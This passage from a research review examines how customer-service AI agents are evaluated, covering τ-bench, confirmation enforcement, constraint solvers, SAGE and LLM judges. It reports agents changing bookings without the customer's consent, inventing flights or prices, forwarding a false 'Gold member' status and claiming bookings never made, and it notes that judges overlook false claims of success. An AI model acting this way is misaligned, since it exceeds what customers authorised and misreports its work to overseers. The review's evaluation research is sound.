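| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure and lower on the stricter one. Many of Mistral's errors involved data. It invented a flight and its price in one airline run, and in another it quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542.

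Cao and colleagues read all 131 overturned airline passes and agreed with the judge on 124. Removing the seven mistakes lowers the shares only slightly, from 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to about 75% for Mistral. This check covers only the runs that the judge flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

The six conditions also carry equal weight, so a run fails whether the agent illegally cancels a ticket or merely leaves out an exception when explaining the baggage rules. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would probably lower the overturned shares.

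Some flagged runs raise doubts about the test itself. In one, Mistral passed despite cancelling a reservation for a reason that, according to the judge, didn't qualify. If the final database had to match the answer key, the key must contain the same cancellation, so either the key was wrong or the judge misread the policy. Princeton found this kind of contradiction in the original tasks.

### The Gold member and the phantom booking

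In one GPT-5 run, a customer complained about a delayed flight and claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed the membership as "regular", but still transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The run passed because the database hadn't changed. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given the customer compensation meant for Gold members.

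In the phantom booking mentioned earlier, also by GPT-5, a customer called Sophia Taylor wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The policy didn't allow her to cancel, change the date or add insurance late. The agent refused all three and offered a new booking for 22 May at $186. The simulator accepted in the same message that ended the conversation, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking.

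The run passed because the database was unchanged, as the answer key required. If the simulator had continued for one more turn and the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, even though the policy allows new bookings and the customer had agreed to the price. A new booking would satisfy the task's written assertions, which require only that the original reservation stay unchanged, but the database comparison penalises any change.

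Cao and colleagues describe this as arguably the best customer service in their set. That description is generous because the agent also tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer, but the missing booking was not the agent's fault. In a second run, a widower's confirmed $771 booking was also missing. Execution failures made up 19% of the violations in GPT-5's overturned airline passes, a larger share than for the other two models. Some of these failures may result from how the simulator ends conversations.

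### Changes without the customer's consent

The airline policy in τ-bench requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Agents rarely have trouble following this rule when customers are cooperative. In Sikaroudi's ordinary run, Claude Haiku 5.5 waited for a "yes" before every change.

Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. An agent could still pass every task by asking twice, but the standard agent often changed the database without a "yes". It did so in 29 of 128 task-runs with Haiku and in 13 of 50 tasks with the older GPT-4.1.

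Most of these violations did not lower the ordinary score. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks. Those customers had received the change they wanted, so the missing confirmation may not have harmed them. Another run shows why agents are required to confirm changes. A customer asked GPT-4.1 to downgrade a family's flights and then told it to stop asking. The agent made a new booking that nobody had requested, and only later modified the original one.

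Concordat, Sikaroudi's software, enforces the rule instead of stating it in the prompt. It keeps the conversation in one of two states, "chatting" or "confirmed". While the customer is chatting, the model has access only to lookup tools. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the conversation to "confirmed" and makes the booking tools available. Any other customer message moves it back to "chatting".

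| | Haiku 5.5, standard | Haiku 5.5, Concordat | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Concordat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-runs | 128 | 128 | 50 | 50 |
| With an unconfirmed change | 29 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Passed | 112 | 105 | 20 | 22 |

The zeros follow from the design because the software and the measure use the same test for a "yes". That test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

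The differences in task success were not statistically significant, but the rule may still lower it. For Haiku, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about one. Haiku with Concordat failed 13 task-runs that the standard agent passed, and in 11 of these it transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to ask again instead of transferring. The GPT-4.1 test used these instructions and showed no loss, but the model had also changed, so the result can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

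*MANTRA* (2026) covers more of the written procedure by checking individual steps, including whether an agent changes data too early. Across five runs of each of 285 tasks, none of the six models tested came close to full compliance. Qwen3.6 36B was the best model on the airline and retail tasks and never changed data too early in them.

### Steps in the wrong order

A program can check from the log whether confirmation came before booking, because this is a simple rule about order. Longer procedures are harder to write as rules. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, try to detect departures from a procedure using only the text of the conversation. They call these departures "procedural hallucination", but most would not be hallucinations as defined here, because every sentence may still be true.

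Two copies of a language model acted out 2,134 conversations that followed a set procedure, in domains such as hotels, restaurants and rides. To produce test material with known errors, each conversation was then replayed from the same random seed, and at one of four points the agent was instructed to make one of four kinds of error: switching to a different procedure, pursuing a different goal, taking on a conflicting goal, or skipping, repeating or reversing steps. In one example of a skipped step, the agent announces that it has booked an apartment viewing before it has asked which apartment. Each conversation has 16 altered versions, which makes 36,278 conversations including the originals.

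Their measure for order is FlowKL. It groups the turns of correct conversations into steps and counts how often each step follows another. A conversation's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its transitions. Take an invented hotel procedure with these figures:

| Transition | Probability in correct conversations |
|---|---|
| Search, then offer | 0.90 |
| Offer, then confirm | 0.80 |
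| Confirm, then book | 0.90 |
| Offer, then book | 0.02 |

A conversation that completes all four steps scores (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90)^(1/3) = 0.87. One that skips the confirmation scores (0.90 × 0.02)^(1/2) = 0.13. FlowKL compares the distribution of scores in a set of conversations with the distribution in the correct set, so it can show that an agent has drifted from its procedure over many conversations.

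The published formula includes only transitions that occur somewhere in the correct conversations. If none of them went straight from offer to booking, the formula would leave out that jump, and the faulty conversation would score 0.90, higher than the correct one.

FlowKL still did well in the test. An error that starts earlier leaves more of the conversation off course, so a good measure should rank the earliest of the four starting points as worst and the latest as least bad. For skipped, repeated or reversed steps, FlowKL's agreement with this ranking was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two older measures scored 0.79 and 0.76, but the overall differences between the three were not significant.

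A second measure, FlowScore, compares two individual conversations by matching each turn with the most similar turn in the other. Burdisso and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet take order into account. It would therefore detect no difference between a correct conversation and a copy with the turns shuffled.

Another method was to flag the first improbable transition in a conversation, so that errors could be caught as they happened. These detectors flagged 93% to 95% of the altered conversations, but also 12% to 16% of the correct ones. They misplaced the start of the error by about two turns on average, counting both speakers' turns. That is often tolerable, but a flag that comes two turns late could come after the booking has been made. Since the detectors use only the text of the conversation, they also can't determine whether the agent made the booking.

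### Outcomes alone, or procedure as well

The main argument for judging only outcomes is that the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the conversation, so two laboratories that run the same program on the same logs get the same score. An outcome test also lets the agent solve a problem in a way the designers didn't foresee, provided the expected final state is right, while a test that requires particular steps may penalise a harmless shortcut. Customers also mostly care whether they have the right seat on the right flight.

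Scores for following procedure depend much more on the grader. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, scored GPT-5.4 on 500 customer-support scenarios. It passed 90.6% of them under fixed rules, which mainly checked that it had called the required tools and that the conversation had ended. Five language-model judges, which also considered whether it had followed the procedure, each passed it on between 33.8% and 58.6%. The fixed rules were a weaker test than comparing databases, so the gap doesn't show how much τ-bench misses. But the judges' pass rates for the same conversations differed by almost 25 points, which is a serious weakness.

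The argument for checking procedure is that a reservation records only part of what matters to a customer. It doesn't show what departure time the agent quoted, whether it misstated a rule or whether it obtained consent. The Air Canada case would have passed a database check, because the error was in what the chatbot said about refunds. Procedure also matters for reliability, because an agent that skips confirmation makes the right booking only when it guesses the customer's wishes correctly.

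A program can do some procedural checks without a judge, such as testing whether a "yes" came before each change. It could also compare the times and prices in a reply with the latest tool result, which would have caught the 5 pm departure. Other questions, such as whether a transfer was appropriate, still need judgment. Reporting these results next to the outcome score would be more useful than multiplying them into one number, because an airline could then see whether its agent books the wrong flights or books the right ones without permission.

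## Automatic detection of errors

An outcome score can show that a booking went wrong, but a developer fixing the agent also needs to know which statement was wrong. A detection program can apply fixed rules, use a solver to find which combinations of values are possible, or have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade the conversation.

### The constraint-solver method

*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, by Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, treats a conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, a list of values each variable may take, and constraints on which values can occur together. The method has four steps:

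1. Mark every slot value in the conversation, such as "cheap", and every count of venues, such as "three". Each mention becomes a variable.
2. Attach constraints to the variables, using the six patterns below.
3. Run the solver on these constraints and the database.
4. Compare these solutions with the conversation. If none matches, take the closest one. The values that differ from it are the suspected errors.

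| Pattern | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value belongs to the right slot | "A restaurant in the ..." can take "north" but not "Indian" |
| C2 | Mentions of the same value stay the same | The user asks for Italian food, and the reply is about Italian food |
| C3 | Values of one slot within a message differ | "We have Thai, Indian or French restaurants" |
| C4 | If a message reports no match, the database has none | "There are no Thai restaurants" |
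| C5 | If a message reports a match, the database has at least one | "We have many Thai restaurants in the centre" |
| C6 | If a message gives a number, it equals the number in the database | "There are two Thai restaurants" |

The paper's main example has a database of three restaurants in the centre: Taberna (Spanish, cheap), Espana (Spanish, moderate) and Beirut (Lebanese, cheap). The user asks for Spanish food. The system replies that three restaurants serve Spanish food, one cheap and the other moderate, and asks for a price range. The user then wants a cheap Spanish restaurant in any area, and the system offers Beirut, which it describes as cheap and Lebanese.

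C6 rules out "three", because the database has only two Spanish restaurants. C2 rules out "Lebanese", because the user asked for Spanish. Changing only that word to "Spanish" would describe Beirut as a cheap Spanish restaurant, which breaks C5. The closest solution therefore changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna". A program that checked only the last message against the database would find no error, because Beirut is cheap and Lebanese.

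The example also shows a gap in C2. The paper defines this pattern for mentions that share both a slot and a value, but "Spanish" and "Lebanese" don't share a value, so there has to be another way to establish that they should match. Linking every mention of a cuisine would catch the error, but it would also flag users who change their minds. When researchers plant an error in a correct conversation, they can take the link from the original, but a live conversation has no correct original.

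### Accuracy on planted errors

Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini tested the method on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ 2.3, each paired with a small database. They left half unchanged and altered random values in the rest to make them conflict with the database, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the labels | How the solver applied the constraints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | To the whole conversation | 91.6% |
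| Human annotators | To each turn separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | To the whole conversation | 75.9% |

Only the GPT-4o version could run on new conversations without human help. GPT-4o first listed the slot values in each message, then corrected the list and kept only areas, cuisines and prices. The drop from 91.6% to 75.9% amounts to about 17 conversations, and the paper attributes these errors mainly to GPT-4o's labels.

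Before the test, the researchers used manual inspection and the solver to find and remove the human conversations that were already inconsistent, about 10% of the total. They attributed these inconsistencies to annotation errors. The "consistent" half of the test had therefore already been screened with the solver, the method under test, which probably reduced the number of false alarms.

The even split also makes the method look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 live conversations contain an error, and the GPT-4o version classifies 75.9% of both faulty and sound conversations correctly. It would flag about 76 faulty conversations and 217 sound ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged conversations would contain an error.

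### Refilling 950 conversations

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the slot values in 950 MultiWOZ conversations with blanks. Four language models filled the blanks using a database, and the solver checked the results. The paper uses two measures:

- **Global consistency accuracy** is the number of conversations that satisfy every constraint, divided by the number of conversations.
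- **Variable consistency accuracy** is the number of values that agree with the closest solution, divided by the number of values.

The Spanish example has 11 marked values, of which three are wrong. It fails the global measure and scores 8/11, or 73%, on the variable measure.

| Filled in by | Global | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent value for the slot | 6% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 8% |
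| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 41% |
| o1 | 14% | 42% |

These scores are a poor guide to how often a booking agent contradicts itself, because the models also had to guess what the user had said. Labruna and Magnini (2024) give an example in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, an earlier version of the study. The database has a British restaurant and a European one. The type of food is left blank in the user's request, and the system replies that there are no such restaurants. A consistent answer needs a cuisine missing from the database, but the instructions told the model to fill the blanks from the database. The model filled in "European", which made the system's reply contradict the database.

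Other blanks are ambiguous. "A ... restaurant" could take a cuisine or a price, but C1 accepts only the type of value that appeared in the original.

Some conversations may also have been impossible to fill correctly. In the 2024 study, 56 of 131 had no solution, and all 56 scored zero. Leaving them out would raise GPT-3.5's global score from 15% to about 27%. The 2026 paper's table of solution counts lists only conversations with at least one solution, which make up 744 of the 950. If the other 206 had no solution and also scored zero, leaving them out would raise the best global score from 14% to about 18%, and the best variable score from 42% to about 61%.

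Both papers conclude that the database constraints are the hardest for models to satisfy, because dropping C4, C5 and C6 raises the scores to 23% and 56%. The later paper may be repeating the older results, since it reports the same two figures despite using different models and seven times as many conversations. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

### SAGE: checking each change of state

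Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, compare the dialogue state before and after each turn. A developer first writes a specification of the slots, which of them the agent must fill, the order in which it may ask for them, and when it may confirm. The program then looks for four errors, shown here with the hotel example:

- **Ignored user value:** the user asks for parking, but the new state doesn't include it.
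- **Wrong next field:** the agent asks for a detail out of the permitted order.
- **Premature confirmation:** the agent confirms the room before the user has given the number of nights.
- **Unsupported value:** the state now says "south", which nothing in the conversation supports.

Fixed rules decide as many checks as they can. For others, a small language model estimates the probability that the conversation supports a value and the probability that it contradicts the value. The model abstains if the two probabilities differ by less than 0.20. For example, if it estimates 0.55 for support and 0.40 for contradiction, the difference is 0.15 and the check remains undecided.

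A larger language model can be used to resolve the remaining checks, but adding it never improved the results. The recommended version, SAGE-Core, omits it and still resolves 81% to 91% of checks. A turn fails if any check finds an error. If no check finds an error but some remain unresolved, the turn is undecided, and the published scores count it as acceptable.

Khoury and colleagues planted errors in about half the turns of four test sets. The table shows the results for 250 MultiWOZ turns with all four kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged turns that contained a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines precision and recall.

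| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Model fees per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Core | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | $0 |
| GPT-4.1, one call per turn | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | $1.74 |
| GPT-4.1, six samples per turn | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 | $4.68 |

The single-call judge found more errors but raised many more false alarms. SAGE-Core's cost of zero excludes the user's own computer, though an ordinary laptop was enough to run it. No LLM judge did significantly better than SAGE-Core on any of the four sets. After correction for multiple comparisons, SAGE-Core did significantly better than the best GPT-4.1 judge on only one of them.

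Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular for three of the four errors. They planted a premature confirmation by having the agent confirm with a required slot empty, which is the same condition the rule checks for.

Two people therefore labeled 200 turns without knowing where the planted errors were, and they agreed on 194. Against their labels, SAGE-Core had an F1 of 0.825, significantly below the best LLM judge's 0.904. Almost all of the difference came from ignored user values. The annotators saw an error in only 1 of 30 such turns, while SAGE-Core flagged 17. Without these turns, the scores were 0.909 and 0.920, too close to tell apart.

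The annotators could see both states but may not have compared them slot by slot. A lost parking condition also does no visible harm until the agent searches or books, so a person who judges one turn at a time could easily dismiss it. The human labels are therefore not a reliable standard for this error.

### MIRAGE-Bench: judging the next action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, study hallucinated actions, which they define as actions unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it currently observes. In one case, an agent tries to switch from a chat with Mike Chen to one with Mark Johnson. The page doesn't change, but the agent carries on as if it had and sends Mark's password details to Mike. A booking agent could make the same mistake by announcing a reservation after a payment page failed to load.

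An agent's errors are hard to reproduce because it may take a different path on each run. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six environments, including τ-bench, and saved a snapshot of everything the agent could see just before a risky decision. Each tested model receives the same snapshot and chooses the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judges the reasoning and action using instructions written for that type of risk. When a page has failed to change, for example, it gives 2 points if the agent recognises the failure, 1 if it responds sensibly without mentioning it, and 0 if it proceeds as though the step had worked. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0.

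GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.8%. These figures don't measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments likely to cause errors. Each snapshot also covers only one step, so an agent that looks up a missing fact gets 1 point whether or not it would later have made something up.

The paper validates the judge by comparing its scores with human scores on 160 samples, spread roughly evenly over the three levels. The scores matched on 75.6% of samples. Chance agreement would be about a third, so kappa is roughly 0.63. On hallucinated actions alone, agreement was 78.9%, which means the judge missed about one in five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested as an alternative judge, reached 89.5% on these. The paper does not report a separate false-alarm rate.

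The judge's verdicts also depended on the layout of its instructions. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the sections and changed the headings without altering the meaning, o4-mini gave the same score as before in 87.5% of cases with one layout and 77.5% with another. Given this much variation, the three-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini is weak evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

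### The reliability of LLM judges

Language-model judges do best when they are given a written list of what a correct conversation must contain. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a list of subgoals for each task and took the majority verdict over several runs. The verdicts agreed very closely with a human rater's (kappa 0.84 to 0.92). In *ToolTurns* (2026), agreement between a judge and human annotators was 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue.

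A judge can also fail on a question that sounds simple. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, checked a flight-booking agent against 20 rules, using a program for 16 and a judge for four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judge's cases and agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched them on only 39.6%, with a kappa of 0.08, barely better than chance. One of the judge's rules required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and every violation of that rule it reported in this sample was a false alarm.

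False reports grow when a system learns from the judge's scores. Mishra and colleagues trained a simulated customer to provoke rule violations and rewarded it for each one found. With one training method, the number of missing confirmations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed-rule check verified none of them.

The grading instructions can also omit the errors that matter most. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a food-ordering agent in commercial use. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed. Its instructions covered the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, but not whether the agent had kept track of the order. When the agent broke a rule about confirming orders, the judge either missed the violation or classified it as a "brand voice" problem.

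More capable models still need a complete record. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) restored tool calls that were missing from the material given to judges. When Claude Opus 5 saw the record only up to the step being judged, it flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps without the calls and 20 with them. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged about as many faulty steps with the calls (20) as without them (22), but the number of comparison steps it flagged fell from 23 of 30 to 7, an improvement that a count of detected errors would miss.

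Judges may also rely heavily on the agent's account of its own work. Advani tested judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where agents signal completion through a database entry instead of a closing message. The best judge ranked a false claim of success as more suspect than a true one only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Simple classifiers, including one based on word frequencies, worked well within each benchmark but needed labelled examples for training.

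Finding the step that caused an error is even harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models tested in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), located it in 41.1% of cases. On errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, five commercial models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by removing every case on which four language models fully agreed. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step 78% of the time.

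### What each method needs and misses

SAGE needs a written workflow and the state before and after each turn, while the solver needs labelled values and a database. A judge can work from the conversation alone, but then it cannot check facts or actions that appear only in the database or the log. The table applies the tested versions of these methods to errors from the hotel example.

| Error | SAGE-Core | Solver with GPT-4o's labels | LLM judge |
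|---|---|---|---|
| The agent offers Elm Court, which doesn't exist, and the user accepts | Misses it, because the name now appears in the conversation | Misses it, because the labels leave out names | Can find it if given the search results |
| The agent loses the parking condition | Can find it, but caught only half of such errors on MultiWOZ | Misses it, because the labels leave out parking | Found at most 2 of 30 similar errors from the conversation alone |
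| The agent gives a false phone number | Misses it, because the state holds only the user's values | Misses it, because the labels leave out phone numbers | Can find it if given the hotel's record |
| The agent gives a reference number without making a booking | Misses it if every required slot has a value | Misses it, because tool calls aren't variables | Can find it if given the log |

Some of these gaps come from how the methods are currently implemented, not from the methods themselves. Labelling hotel names would let the solver catch Elm Court through C5. A simple rule could check each reference number against the results in the log, which would be more reliable than searching the reply for phrases such as "your booking is confirmed".

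A solver can also analyze actions if someone describes what each tool requires and changes. *MANTRA* does this for rules such as "check the stock before assigning a warehouse worker", using the Z3 solver to look for sequences of tool calls on which its formal description of the procedure and its list of checks disagree. This tests the benchmark itself, so developers can find a contradictory rule before it causes a correct agent to fail.

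## Checking an answer before it is given

Finding a wrong booking afterwards helps the developer but is too late for the traveller, so an agent can also check its answer before it replies. The prompts for failed searches and the required "yes" before a booking are simple checks of this kind. More ambitious systems call a language model a second time to check the first call's output. The extra call takes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

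### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model, the examiner, question another about a factual claim, on the theory that a false claim will eventually lead to a contradiction. They used trivia questions and gave the examiner no reference material. With ChatGPT in both roles, a majority vote over three examinations caught 76% to 84% of the false answers, depending on the dataset. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%.

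Zhao and colleagues adapted this to the conditions a booking agent infers. At each turn, their system works as follows:

1. A language model acting as the "respondent" reads the conversation and proposes values for slots that are still blank. If the user mentions driving to Cambridge, it might propose `parking = yes`.
2. A "judge" model questions the respondent about its proposals. It can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds.
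3. The judge marks each proposal true or false, treating contradictory or evasive answers as grounds for rejection.
4. Fixed rules turn the accepted proposals into slots and values, and the value matching described earlier swaps each value for the nearest one in the database or, below a similarity of 0.7, drops it.
5. A policy trained by trial and error reads the enlarged state and chooses the next action, such as offering a hotel. In training it earns 60 points for completing every part of the goal, loses 30 for failing and loses one point per turn.

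The judge examines what the user wants, not the agent's reply, so it would not catch a false phone number. The training reward does not directly penalise one either.

### Fewer errors and fewer failures

Zhao and colleagues counted hallucinations in 6.5% of 200 dialogues with cross-examination, inconsistencies in 7.5% and constraint violations in 5.0%, down from 23.5%, 22.0% and 17.0%. Each rate fell by roughly 70%, which is too much to be due to chance. But the counts come from the system's own developers, and the annotators may have known which dialogues had been checked.

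It is also unclear why a check on the user's conditions would prevent so many invented venues. A wrong condition might lead the agent to search for a hotel that doesn't exist and then make one up. Or the language model may have written the replies itself for this count, unlike in the main test, where the policy chose the actions.

Zhao and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and ran it with simulated users on MultiWOZ. The table gives the results in per cent.

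| Version | Complete | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| No cross-examination | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| Model's own confidence, fixed threshold | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted threshold | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| No value matching | 57.3 | 51.2 |
| Up to 5 formatting retries instead of matching | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Up to 20 formatting retries instead of matching | 78.8 | 71.1 |
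| Trained policy alone (PPO) | 49.1 | 38.2 |

Cross-examination cut the share of failed conversations by 45%, from 51.0% to 27.9%, a smaller fall than in the hand-counted errors. Nearly all of the improvement came from more conversations reaching the end, since the ratio of successful to completed conversations was about nine to ten with or without the check.

The pattern was different for the DQN policy. When Zhao and colleagues added the whole language-model part to it, the Success rate rose from 31.2% to 67.8%, while the Complete rate rose only from 70.9% to 77.9%.

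The confidence tests weaken the case for cross-examination. In these versions, the model rated its own confidence between 0 and 1, and the system discarded anything below a threshold. Success was 60.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.85 and 67.0% with one that changed during training. The changing threshold achieved more than three quarters of the gain from cross-examination without a judge. Its precision and recall were slightly higher than the full system's, although its Success rate was five points lower. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the questioning takes, so a developer can't tell whether the five-point gain justifies the added time.

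The retry tests replaced value matching with a stricter prompt. The model had to write slots and values in the database's own terms, and a parser returned malformed output for another attempt. With 20 retries, Success came within about a point of the full system, which suggests that much of the benefit of value matching comes from getting the format right. But the system took 8.4 times as long to run with 20 retries, compared with only 1.2 times as long with five. This is odd because four times as many retries should take at most 4.8 times the original running time, unless each attempt also gets slower.

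The last row of the table raises a bigger doubt, because the 38.2% baseline appears to be weak, which makes the whole system's improvement look larger. ConvLab-2's front page lists 71.7% Success for a PPO policy that uses no large language model, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues' full system, and 81.3% for a system of hand-written rules and templates. Those results come from an older version of the simulator, and the training may also have differed, so they don't show that the language model adds nothing.

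### One model in both roles

In Zhao and colleagues' system, the same model plays respondent and judge by default. This could be a weakness, because the model may make the same factual error in both roles. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that, in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had also answered some of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suggest that the model held a consistent set of false beliefs. This could also explain why the Acorn answer was still wrong about the price after cross-examination. Looking up the price in the hotel table would have revealed the error.

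Zhao and colleagues tried using a different model for each role and concluded that using one model for both works slightly better. Their figures don't support this once the main results for GPT-4o-mini are included. The table shows Success as a percentage.

| | Qwen-14B as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B as respondent | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini as respondent | 70.9 | 68.1 |

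The two single-model pairs average 70.1% success and the two mixed pairs 70.6%. A simpler explanation is that Qwen-14B does slightly better than GPT-4o-mini in either role. The success rate also doesn't measure how many false beliefs the two roles shared, so the test doesn't settle the original concern.

Separating the roles of proposer and judge may help even when the same model fills both. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and finds that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. A judge that treats the proposal as another speaker's claim might partly avoid this blind spot, though neither paper tested booking agents.

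### Asking the model to check its own answer

Steindl, Kestler and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved, Strong Baseline for Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, used a much simpler method. After each step of Hudeček and Dušek's pipeline, they used a second prompt that told the model to make sure its previous response was correct. For the dialogue state, they repeated the required format, prohibited extra words and invented values, and told the model to give the same answer again if nothing was wrong. This doubled the number of model calls.

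The table shows results for some of the models on the MultiWOZ 2.2 recordings, in per cent.

| Model | Whole state right, no check | Whole state right, check | Success, no check | Success, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 41 | 32 | 53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 37 | 12 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 44 | 47 | 63 | 64 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 47 | 45 | 60 | 49 |
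| Tk-Instruct-11B | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The largest gains are stronger evidence of better formatting than of greater truthfulness. Llama-3.1-405B had mostly returned empty answers to the state prompt, and the check let it try again. In one printed example, a model wrote a usable state and then began explaining its reasoning, and the check removed the explanation. Qwen-2.5-14B already followed the format well, and its Success rate fell by 11 points with the check. Its BLEU score rose from 3.3 to 6.1, which means its replies moved closer to the wizards' wording.

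Steindl and colleagues don't report Inform. Since a dialogue must pass Inform to count toward Success, Llama-3.1-405B's Inform rate was at least 46% with the check and at least 4% without it. The check's effect on Inform is therefore unknown, and some of the gain in Success may come from replies that gave more of the requested facts about the same venues.

A check can do harm because it also examines correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that a single self-verification call broke more correct answers than it repaired. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 states right, and its check flags 60% of the wrong states but also 20% of the right ones. The check will flag 12 wrong states and 16 right ones. A more accurate agent needs a check with a lower false-alarm rate, because there are more right states to flag by mistake and fewer wrong ones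 to catch.

The worse reply can also score higher on Success. In an example that Steindl and colleagues label negative, the unchecked model says it has booked a restaurant and gives a reference number. After the check, it describes the restaurant and asks how many people will be dining. Their pipeline searches the database but has no step that makes a booking, so the unchecked reply confirmed a booking that had not been made, but its reference placeholder would still earn credit.

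### Unsupported values and missing ones

Removing doubtful values from the state has its own drawback, which Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured on MultiWOZ 2.4 in *Know Your Mistakes*. They added a classifier to a language model to estimate the probability that each slot belongs in the state. A program then removes low-probability slots and prompts the model for the values of high-probability slots that are missing. The table gives the percentage of turns for Llama 3.1 8B.

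| Correction | Whole state right | An unsupported slot | A missing slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| Remove slots below 0.3 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 22.9 |
| Add slots at 0.5 or above | 69.3 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Remove below 0.1, add at 0.5 or above | 70.5 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

In the second row, unsupported values fell by more than a third, but the number of turns with a missing slot rose by a quarter and the share of fully correct states hardly changed. Counting only unsupported values would make this look like a success. In the hotel example, a program that removes the parking condition adds no unsupported values, but the user still ends up at Birch Lodge.

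Dey and colleagues also tried asking the user about each suspected error instead of correcting it silently. With GPT-4o mini playing a cooperative user, 70.8% of states were correct, about the same as with automatic correction. An extra question is a small nuisance for a traveller, but it can settle an ambiguous request that self-checking could not resolve.

### Why conversations still fail

After cross-examination, the three kinds of error that Zhao and colleagues counted appeared in at most 38 of the 200 dialogues (13 + 15 + 10), or 19%, and in fewer if some dialogues had more than one kind. But 27.9% of the simulated conversations failed. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of the failures contained none of these errors, even if every counted error made a conversation fail.

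Most of the failures look like conversations that never finished. The full system's Complete rate was 80.1%, so about 20 of the 28 points of failure were probably incomplete conversations. The published lengths fit this. Successful conversations averaged 12.51 turns and all conversations 17.35, which implies an average of 29.9 turns for the failed ones. The limit was 30. (The same calculation gives 34.6 turns for the version with the adjusted confidence threshold, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or the limit must have varied.)

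A conversation can fail by running out of turns even if nobody says anything false. ConvLab-2's developers tested a system whose policy and wording came from rules and templates, so no generative model could invent a hotel. It still failed in 35.8% of 1,000 simulated conversations. It misread 34% of requests for a hotel's postcode as requests for the hospital's, and the simulated user often failed to recognise a statement about parking. Sometimes the user repeated a request until the turns ran out. Requests for a phone number caused more than half of these loops in the hotel domain. Zhao and colleagues used the same toolkit, mostly with its default settings, so their system may have run into some of the same problems, which questioning the inferred conditions would do little to fix.

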